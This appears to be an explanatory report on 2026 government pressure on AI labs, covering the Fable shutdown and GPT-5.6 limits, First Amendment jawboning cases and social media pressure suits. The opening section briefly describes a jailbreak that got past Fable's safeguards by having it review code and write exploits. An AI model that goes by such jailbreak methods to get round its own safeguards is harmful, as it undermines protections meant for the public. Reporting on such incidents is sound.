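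On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable, meaning a way to get around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Both sides agree that on Friday, before issuing any order, officials wanted the model taken down and Anthropic kept it online. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from using either model. By about 10 p.m., users everywhere had lost access to Fable.

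David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". The administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company patched the flaw. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a "cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

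Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents the flaw as minor. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over similar findings, no frontier lab could release anything new. The statement does not mention an offer to leave Fable online if the company repaired it. Anthropic later trained a new filter to block the technique, but that took longer than 90 minutes, so on the timetable its source described, the company could comply only by taking the models down.

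Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report.

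The government's public reasons were also hard to match up. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that in the letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick's reason is compatible with Sacks's, since a jailbreak might help such users. But foreign spies could misuse any sufficiently capable model, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set.

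Some observers saw the order as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Brown wrote in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that it "sure looks like payback" and pointed to a post Hegseth made the day after the order, celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Revenge seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Amazon and other companies raised the alarm and the administration had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. But Anthropic's standing with officials probably affected how they handled the alarm. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of the company's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

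Anthropic and the government then held "intense, daily talks", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after it went offline.

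The new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic went well beyond fixing the flaw, promising to give officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of these commitments expanded work the company was already doing. Still, the executive order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, and Anthropic was negotiating while its newest models were off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

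The day after the shutdown, a person familiar with the episode told Axios what other labs would conclude: "Companies will not screw with the White House." Less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### An illustrative calculation

A lab can decide to comply without hearing a threat, as a simple calculation shows. All the figures in it are invented for illustration.

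Suppose officials ask a lab to hold back a model for 12 days, and each day without the model costs the lab $20 million. Complying costs 12 × $20 million, or $240 million. If the lab refuses, it expects a 50 percent chance that the government will shut the model down for 30 days, and otherwise no consequences. Refusing costs an average of 0.5 × 30 × $20 million, or $300 million, so a lab that wants the lower average cost complies.

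The break-even chance, *p*, is the one at which the expected cost of a shutdown equals the cost of the delay: *p* × $600 million = $240 million, so *p* = 40 percent. The daily cost cancels out, so *p* is the length of the delay divided by the length of the shutdown, 12/30. A lab that earns ten times as much per day would have the same break-even point.

| Lab's estimate of the chance of a shutdown | Average cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
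|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $240 million | Refuse |
| 40% | $240 million | $240 million | Equal |
| 50% | $300 million | $240 million | Comply |

A lab's decision depends on its estimate of the chance that officials will punish it for refusing, and officials can change that estimate without contacting the lab. Suppose the lab puts the chance at 10 percent in May and would launch on time despite a request to wait. In June it sees a competitor lose two models to government action in one evening, and it raises its estimate to 50 percent. If an official now repeats the request, the lab waits.

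The durations seen in June 2026 make compliance look less attractive. GPT-5.6 was on limited release for about 12 days, and Fable was offline for about 19. That puts the break-even chance of a shutdown at 12/19, or about 63 percent, and a lab counting only lost days would refuse if it thought the chance was lower. But a shutdown can also drive away customers and harm a lab's dealings with the agencies that will test its next model. At $20 million a day, 19 days offline would cost $380 million, and another $220 million in lasting damage would bring the break-even chance back down to 40 percent. A cautious board might comply at an even lower chance to avoid the worst outcome.

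The calculation covers only one request. If a lab always gives in, officials learn that asking works and may ask more often. A lab that expects many requests might therefore refuse the first one, even at a loss, to discourage the rest. Fast courts would also make refusal less harmful to the lab by shortening the shutdown or reducing the damage that follows.

### Other reasons to agree

Labs may also comply because they share the government's concern. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public before the White House objected to wider access, and OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for a phased launch of GPT-5.6. Rozenshtein notes that days before the Fable order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.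 A company with these views might honor a well-founded request even if it had nothing to fear. Anthropic kept Fable online in June because it did not think the evidence justified taking the model down.

Government testing can also be useful to a lab. After the Fable episode, Anthropic could report that CAISI had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Customers may trust that assessment more than a company's own assurances. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With such a scale, Anthropic could have argued in June that the Amazon finding fell below the threshold for a recall.

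A lab that waits alone may lose customers to a newer model. Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, described the labs as being on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. If officials hold its rivals back too, the lab loses fewer customers and might even gain. In the illustrative calculation, if each day of delay cost $10 million instead of $20 million while the cost of a shutdown stayed the same, the lab would comply whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 20 percent.

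There is little evidence that labs have asked for such restraints on one another. Axios named only Amazon among the companies that called officials about Fable, and Amazon would have been hurting its own investment. American officials also cannot hold back Chinese developers, whose systems had already matched the best US models in two cybersecurity evaluations that Axios cited in June. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's new role "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value all American labs less if officials can delay their most profitable products.

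## When does government pressure break the First Amendment?

The First Amendment lets officials persuade people not to speak but forbids them to coerce people into silence. Officials can persuade a lab to delay a new model by convincing it that the model is dangerous, but they may be coercing the lab if they make it fear retaliation for the release. The First Amendment protects a model's release from such coercion only if the release is a form of speech, which lawyers dispute.

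### Why officials may persuade

Officials do not have to be neutral when they speak. A health secretary can urge people to get vaccinated without giving equal time to opponents of vaccines. In the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that a government takes a viewpoint whenever it pursues a policy, and that it "could barely function" if it had to be neutral about its own work. An official may therefore criticize an opinion forcefully and hope others will reject it too. Voters who dislike what officials say can vote them out.

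President Biden accused social media platforms of killing people by spreading medical misinformation. Lakier considers even an accusation this harsh lawful if it carries no threat.

But voters can judge only what they hear about. Sotomayor wrote that when an official makes threats in a private meeting, the ballot box is "an especially poor check". Officials made most of their 2026 requests to AI labs in private.

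### *Bantam Books* and the Rhode Island notices

The modern rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The commission's job was to educate the public about obscene publications and recommend prosecutions, but it could not ban a book or prosecute anyone itself. It sent distributors lists of publications that most of its members considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. By January 1960 it had listed more than a hundred, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*.

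Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied most of the state with the books of four New York publishers, received at least 35 of these notices. They asked for the firm's cooperation or thanked it in advance, and said that local police also had the list. One notice said that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein refused new orders for the listed books, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. According to testimony, it wanted to avoid "some sort of a court action".

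The four publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court ruled against them on this point because Silverstein was free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. It agreed that ignoring the notices would have broken no law, but held that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, since "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

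The Court objected most to the notices replacing a trial. To convict a bookseller, the state had to prove in court that a book was obscene. The commission got books off the shelves without a hearing or review by a judge. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene. The Court treated the scheme as a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it reaches the public. US courts presume such restraints unconstitutional.

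The ruling still allows law enforcement officers to advise a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help it obey the law and avoid prosecution. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter, thought the publishers and distributors could have defended the books in court, and that "a word to the wise" would have cured the commission's overbearing language. But a distributor loses little by dropping a few titles and so has little reason to fight for them, which is partly why the majority let the publishers sue.

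The two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 were in a similar position to the commission. They couldn't penalize the company themselves, but they could talk to agencies that could.

### *Vullo* and the offer of leniency

The Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind for six decades. The next one involved Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. The policy broke New York law, in part by covering intentional crimes.

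On 14 February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, 13 days later and told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She also raised technical insurance violations unrelated to the NRA, and said her department would be "less interested" in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, which Lloyd's agreed to do.

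In April Vullo sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". A press release that day urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. Lloyd's and two other companies later settled with her department. They paid a total of $13.3 million in fines and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programs, even lawful ones.

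The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ordered the NRA's lawsuit dismissed. It found the letters even-handed in tone and saw the offer to Lloyd's as ordinary leniency from a regulator settling a case. All nine justices of the Supreme Court disagreed. Sotomayor wrote that the NRA had to describe conduct that a reasonable listener could take as "a threat of adverse government action", made to punish the group's speech or suppress it. If the complaint was true, Vullo's conduct met that standard. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, because a company that declines it faces the enforcement action it would otherwise have escaped. The illegality of Carry Guard did not help Vullo, because her power to enforce insurance law did not allow her to punish the NRA for its advocacy.

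The Congressional Research Service notes that the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear, and that several appeals courts weigh four factors to find it:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener;
- whether the listener perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The Supreme Court called such factors helpful but not exhaustive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the opinion, added that judges can go wrong by examining each piece of evidence separately, as the Second Circuit had.

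Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who also joined, wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments lawfully coerce people whenever they enforce a law. A court must also find that the coercion harmed someone's speech rights. She thought the link to speech was weaker in *Vullo*, where the pressured companies sold insurance, than in *Bantam Books*, where they sold books. If an AI release is speech, a demand to delay one is closer to *Bantam Books* than to *Vullo*.

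### Intent or force?

Between the two Supreme Court decisions, lower courts disagreed about how to recognize coercion. Lakier finds that some judges used an intent test, which required that the official meant to coerce and that the listener could reasonably tell. Others used a force test, which also required a sufficiently strong threat.

*Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) illustrates the intent test. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-ads website that he accused of promoting sex trafficking. His staff then called to warn that Dart would publicly link the companies to trafficking unless they cut ties with Backpage, and both companies stopped processing its payments. Dart had no power to prosecute the federal crimes his letter suggested, and the companies' executives denied that he had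 coerced them. The Seventh Circuit still ruled against him because he had tried to use the threat of legal sanctions to silence a website.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used the force test in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023). A user claimed that a California election office had pressured Twitter to take down one of his posts. The court rejected the claim, describing coercion as pressure strong enough to "overwhelm the private party".

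Two billboard cases show how much the choice of test can matter. In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), a town official suggested that a bank remove billboards from its land and mentioned possible legal procedures. The bank complied, partly because it wanted to stay in the town's "good graces" while it planned to develop the site. The Third Circuit found no coercion, since the town could threaten only civil proceedings under a zoning rule it had not yet written. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), a New York borough president wrote to a billboard company about a religious group's anti-gay message and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company earned locally. The Second Circuit let the case continue, even though the borough president had no direct power over the company.

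Judges who used the force test worried that a broader rule would stop officials from criticizing businesses or nudging them toward the public interest. Lakier argues that *Vullo* rejected this approach. Vullo's letters contained no explicit threat, and her strongest tool with Lloyd's was an offer to overlook violations. The NRA might well have lost under the force test, yet it won unanimously. Lakier also reads the opinion as covering threats that fail, because the Court treated the listener's reaction only as evidence of what the official had communicated.

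She also argues on practical grounds that judges can rarely measure the strength of informal pressure accurately, because it is hard to see. Even a mild threat can result in censorship, she adds, since a company may give in to it because complying is easy.

There is a good case for reading *Vullo* more narrowly. The Supreme Court said it was not breaking new ground, and it cited *R.C. Maxwell* without criticism as an example of a court weighing the usual factors. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true, and that the group still had to prove them. Bambauer, whose article on the case Lakier disputes, thought the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds without supplying the framework many had hoped for.

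Lakier's reading fits the words of the Court's test better, because the test includes no minimum amount of force. But the test does require both an official's intent and a threat that a reasonable listener could perceive. Vullo had direct power over Lloyd's and offered it a specific bargain, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when the threat is vague or the official has little power.

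Lower courts can therefore still disagree about such cases, which matters to AI labs because of where they are likely to sue. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in California and Washington, DC, where the federal appeals courts used versions of the force test before *Vullo*.

### An invented phone call

Suppose the Commerce Secretary calls the head of an AI lab on a Thursday about a model the lab plans to release on Monday. The secretary says government testers are worried about the model's hacking ability, asks the lab to wait two weeks while they examine it, and adds that the decision is the lab's. The lab agrees to wait. Suppose also that courts treat the release as protected speech.

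This call is probably lawful persuasion. The secretary is polite, gives a reason and mentions no consequences. The secretary's department can use export controls against the lab, which counts against the secretary, but the Supreme Court said that an official's power is "certainly not dispositive".

The table gives estimates of how a court would rule as one fact changes at a time, under two readings of *Vullo*. Under the broad reading, intent decides the case. The narrow reading also requires a strong threat.

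| Change to the original call | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The Education Secretary makes the call | Lawful | Lawful |
| The caller says, "You will not release it on Monday" | Uncertain | Probably lawful |
| The caller says an export-control letter will follow a release | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The caller offers to drop an unrelated investigation | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The caller says, "This department has a long memory" | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
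| The caller threatens a press conference attacking the lab | Uncertain | Probably lawful |
| Commerce forced a rival to withdraw its models two weeks earlier | Uncertain | Probably lawful |

The caller's power over the lab matters. An Education Secretary has little, so the lab's chief has less to fear. Sotomayor made a similar comparison between a letter from a federal prosecutor and one from an out-of-state school board. A White House adviser would fall somewhere in between, unable to issue an export order but with easy access to the people who can.

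The Court in *Bantam Books* noted that the Rhode Island notices read almost like orders. But the notices also mentioned prosecution, so the case does not settle whether a commanding tone is enough by itself to violate the First Amendment.

The export letter version has a clear demand and a clear penalty. The secretary's best defense would be that the call was honest legal advice, which *Bantam Books* permits. That defense would be more convincing if the secretary named the rule and explained why the model fell under it, and less convincing if the letter depended on the lab's cooperation rather than the model's capabilities.

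Suppose the Commerce Department is investigating whether the lab let foreign employees see controlled technology, and the secretary offers to close the case if the lab waits. This closely resembles Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's. The offer would be unlawful even if the lab had broken the export rules.

A remark about the department's long memory names no penalty, but many executives would infer one. The bank in *R.C. Maxwell* similarly worried about keeping the town's goodwill, and the Third Circuit did not consider that coercion.

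The secretary could lawfully hold a press conference and call the lab reckless. Lakier thinks that threatening to hold one unless the lab complies should count as coercion, because if the threat works, officials never have to defend the accusation in public. Courts have been reluctant to agree. In *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a federal commission that had told retailers it might name them as distributors of pornography.

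*The rival's shutdown.* The secretary uses the same polite words as in the original call, but the lab has just seen Commerce take two of a competitor's models off the market, as OpenAI did in June. Judges must consider context, and the Supreme Court read Vullo's mildly worded letters in light of her private meeting with Lloyd's. But Vullo issued the letters and held the meeting herself, and both were about the NRA. A shutdown of another company's models over a separate security concern is weaker evidence of a threat, especially if a different office makes the later request.

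The lab's reaction could strengthen or weaken any of these cases. If its chief wrote to the board that the company could not risk a fight with Commerce, that would support a claim of coercion. Public statements about productive cooperation would help the government, although Sheriff Dart lost despite the card companies' denials. A court may also learn more about the pressure from a lab's decision to give in than from a bookseller's. A shop can drop one novel at almost no cost, while a lab that delays its best model gives up revenue, so it probably either feared the government or agreed with it.

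If courts follow *Bantam Books*, a good motive would not excuse a threat. Rhode Island wanted to protect children, and Lakier points out that the Court did not weigh that aim against the harm to speech. Judges might hesitate to be as strict about a model that could help attackers break into a power grid. Government lawyers would also argue that the secretary wanted to delay a dangerous tool and did not care what message it expressed.

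Officials can lower the legal risk by explaining their reasons and the limits of their powers. If the secretary promised that Commerce would not punish the lab for refusing, and nothing suggested otherwise, the lab would have little basis for a claim.

### Who can sue, and for what?

The lab has the simplest claim because it is the direct target of the pressure. Lakier argues that such a company need not prove that the pressure changed its decision, because the threat to its freedom to choose is the injury. Yet these companies seldom sue the officials who regulate them. Backpage, rather than Visa or MasterCard, sued Dart, and the NRA, rather than the insurers, sued Vullo. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after officials had announced formal penalties, and it won a ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech.

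Users of a delayed model would have a harder time suing. The publishers in *Bantam Books* lost sales of their own books, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 did not create the model. Such a customer might claim a right to receive information, or to use the model for their own speech. Under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose speech a company restricts must also show that the government caused the restriction. OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a phased launch, so its customers would struggle to prove how much of the delay the White House caused.

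Outsiders can still win when the evidence is strong. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026) describes *Rosado v. Bondi*, a case about government pressure on Facebook to remove a group and on Apple to remove an app, both of which let people share information about immigration enforcement. Judge Jorge Alonso found that two former senior Trump administration officials had probably violated the First Amendment. On 5 May 2026 he barred the government from formally or informally pressuring the two companies to suppress the group or the app.

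That order was an injunction, which restrains officials but does not pay for harm they have already caused. A federal statute lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Lakier notes that Congress has never passed an equivalent for First Amendment violations by federal officials, and the Supreme Court has refused to create one. A lab that lost hundreds of millions of dollars because of a cabinet secretary's threat would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from the secretary.

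Even claims against state officials often fail. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. After the NRA's victory in the Supreme Court, its case against Vullo went back to the Second Circuit, where a unanimous panel found her immune in July 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The judges saw only a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and harming the NRA's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*), so the NRA could no longer get damages from Vullo, almost eight years after she met the Lloyd's executives.

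An injunction is therefore the most realistic remedy for a lab, but it may come too late. Anthropic waited 17 days for the court in California to block the Pentagon's measures, which was fast for a case of its size. GPT-5.6 was on limited release for only about 12 days, so an equally fast injunction would have come after the limited release ended.

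## What did pressure on social media companies achieve?

In 2021, federal officials pressed Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to suppress posts about COVID-19 that the officials considered false. Much of the pressure was private, like the 2026 requests to AI labs, but a lawsuit later made many of the messages public. The messages show that the companies agreed to some requests and refused others, and already had their own reasons to remove many of the posts.

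### The 2021 campaign

The sharpest messages on record came from the White House. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes how the director of digital strategy and members of the COVID-19 response team sent Facebook detailed questions about its policies, pushed it to suppress certain content and sometimes recommended new rules. They also wrote to Twitter and YouTube, but less often. When Facebook left up a post the director wanted removed, the director complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

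Officials privately hinted at unspecified consequences. One wrote that the White House was "considering our options" over Facebook's supposed lack of openness. White House communications staff publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The White House could not carry out these threats without Congress.

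Other offices were milder. In July 2021 the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, published an advisory that encouraged platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms and impose "clear consequences" on accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told platforms about trends in misinformation and flagged example posts. The companies initiated some of this contact. Facebook approached the CDC in early 2020 for reliable information to publish, and platforms often asked the agency to check specific claims.

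The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) focused on elections. Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded outsiders' reports of election misinformation to the platforms, usually with a statement that it would not reward or punish a company for its response. The White House is not publicly known to have included a similar assurance with its requests to AI labs.

### How much did the platforms change?

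The platforms had rules against misinformation before the pressure began. Facebook started fact-checking and demoting misleading election posts in 2016 and began removing false health claims in 2018. By January 2020, a year before the Biden administration took office, it was deleting posts about false coronavirus cures. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that officials had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but that the companies often used their own judgment.

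The platforms also kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules as the government wound down its pandemic measures. If pressure from officials had been the only reason for the removals, the companies should have relaxed enforcement once it faded. This evidence is limited, because a company may keep a rule it adopted under pressure just to avoid the trouble of changing it.

Lakier finds many cases in which platforms refused requests and officials grew frustrated. She calls the record of COVID-era jawboning "very mixed" and contrasts it with the 1950s, when booksellers and movie theaters almost always gave in to the police. She suggests the platforms' size and power may explain the difference. Some of her evidence comes from the government's Supreme Court brief, and the government had good reason to emphasize the refusals.

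In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed the company's staff for months over COVID-19 posts, including jokes. He said Meta had changed how it enforced its rules after this pressure, but that the decisions were its own. He did not say in the letter which posts would have stayed up otherwise.

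Officials clearly influenced some decisions, but there is no reliable estimate of how many. In the lawsuit that produced most of the evidence, the lower courts made no finding that the government had caused any particular removal, and the case was decided on that basis.

### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social media users later joined them: three doctors, the owner of a news website and a healthcare activist. The plaintiffs accused dozens of officials and agencies of pressuring platforms to censor them. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, issued a broad injunction and wrote that the case "arguably involves the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history".

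Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, accuses Judge Doughty of inventing some quotations and taking others out of context. For example, Doughty cited an angry White House email to Instagram as proof of coercion, but the email was about a problem with President Biden's own account. Masnick is a fierce critic of the lawsuit, but anyone with the email can check this particular complaint.

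The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, narrowed the injunction but agreed that officials had broken the law. It held that some of them had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions, and it barred them from doing either. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It found that none of the plaintiffs had standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

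Standing is the right to sue, and it requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their speech again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion required them to connect specific people and events:

- a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic;
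- the platform then restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic;
- the same thing was likely to happen again soon;
- an order against the official would probably prevent it.

Most of the plaintiffs failed to show that government pressure had led to the restrictions they complained of. The doctors complained of restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to White House messages to Facebook. The two states relied on Facebook's treatment of a Louisiana legislator's post about children and vaccines but never said when Facebook acted, so it was unclear whether the pressure came first. Jim Hoft, the website owner, blamed an FBI warning that had led platforms to ban hacked material, but his own statement showed that Twitter had restricted him under a different rule, which banned posting intimate images without consent.

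Of the plaintiffs, Jill Hines, the healthcare activist, came closest to showing that officials had caused a platform to restrict her posts. But Facebook had started restricting her posts about COVID-19 before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. Even if officials had caused some of the later restrictions, the pressure had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022. The platforms were also free to keep their rules, so an order against the officials might not have helped her.

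The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people who had been censored. The U.S. Supreme Court called this theory "startlingly broad", since it would let any social media user sue over the censorship of anyone they wanted to read. The Court required a concrete connection between the listener and a specific speaker. This requirement would also be an obstacle for a member of the public who sued because they wanted to use an AI model whose release was delayed.

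Justice Samuel Alito, joined in dissent by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". The majority's rule makes it easy for officials to avoid a ruling, because the people who know why a post came down work for the government or the platform, and neither has much reason to help the person who wrote it. These plaintiffs had obtained extensive evidence from the government and still could not link the officials' conduct to the removal of their posts.

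### The settlement of 2026

The case went back to Doughty's court, where it was called *Missouri v. Biden*. By then Trump was president and Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, was a Republican senator. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree binds the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree*.

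For ten years, those agencies may not threaten five named platforms with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts and the official accounts of the two states, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. The agencies can still share information with platforms and say that a post is wrong. The decree does not bind the White House, whose staff sent the sharpest messages in 2021.

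The government settled *Missouri v. Biden* without admitting wrongdoing, as Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* notes, and no court made a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. However, Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) carries the subheading "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans’ Protected Speech".

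The settlement is also weak evidence of what a court would have decided, because the two sides mostly agreed by then. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the Biden pressure campaign was "one of the most egregious acts of corruption" of that administration. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit by Alex Berenson, a writer critical of COVID-19 vaccines, and said that unlawful coercion of social media companies "has no place in our country".

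### The ICE-tracking apps

Trump had promised to end such pressure on his first day back in office. His executive order of 20 January 2025, quoted in AEI's *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, called government censorship of speech "intolerable in a free society" and pledged that no federal employee would unconstitutionally restrict a citizen's speech. It also directed the attorney general to investigate censorship under Biden.

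Less than nine months later, on 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi took credit for the removal of ICEBlock, an app that let users report the locations of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. She told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store – and Apple did so". Apple removed several similar apps around the same date, including Eyes Up, which Mark Hodges of Indiana created to archive videos of ICE operations.

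On 14 October Bondi posted that Facebook had removed a large group "following outreach" from the Justice Department. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem also posted, thanking the department for the removal. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces both posts from the later court opinion. At about that time, Kassandra Rosado lost the Facebook group she ran for reporting ICE sightings around Chicago.

Both companies cited their own rules. Facebook told Rosado that her group had broken its Community Standards several times. According to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026), Apple told Hodges that Eyes Up violated a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal. Without the officials' statements, Rosado and Hodges would have faced much the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

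They sued Bondi and Noem in Chicago in February 2026. In granting the injunction discussed earlier, Judge Jorge Alonso relied largely on the officials' public statements. He inferred that they had demanded the removals rather than requested them, and had hinted that the companies might face prosecution. His order of 5 May, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), also required government lawyers to notify Apple and Meta, including the employees whom officials had contacted, of the ruling.

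The government asked Alonso to dismiss the case, arguing in part that his court lacked jurisdiction. He refused on 4 August and let the plaintiffs continue gathering evidence, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. On 12 November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent. FIRE, the free speech group that had represented both plaintiffs, announced the agreement the next day in *VICTORY*.

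Joshua Aaron, the creator of ICEBlock, has had less success, although his was the app Bondi named on television. He sued in Washington in December 2025. Apple was not a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025). Although Bondi had boasted that officials got Apple to remove the app, government lawyers argued that Aaron had merely assumed they were responsible and had not ruled out that Apple had independent reasons.

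Aaron says that officials also threatened to prosecute him, and that he dropped plans for an Android version as a result. The government asked the court to dismiss his case in March, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* listed no decision on that request as of mid-November 2026.

| Lawsuit | Evidence of pressure | Possible independent reason for removal | Did the court accept the connection? | Outcome |
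|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Murthy v. Missouri* (COVID-19 and election posts) | Private messages and public criticism | Platform rules older than the pressure | No | Consent decree, March 2026 |
| *Rosado v. Bondi* (Chicago group and Eyes Up) | Officials' public claims of credit | Facebook and Apple said the group and app broke their rules | Yes, in a preliminary ruling | Permanent injunction, November 2026 |
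| *Aaron v. Bondi* (ICEBlock) | Bondi's public claim of credit | Apple's own content rules, as the government argues | No ruling by mid-November 2026 | Undecided |

Rosado and Hodges were able to trace the removals to the government because officials publicly took credit for them, but only one trial judge has accepted this reasoning, and other courts do not have to follow him. The facts were also unusually simple, because officials had asked for specific removals and announced them almost immediately, and the group and the app were still down when their creators sued.

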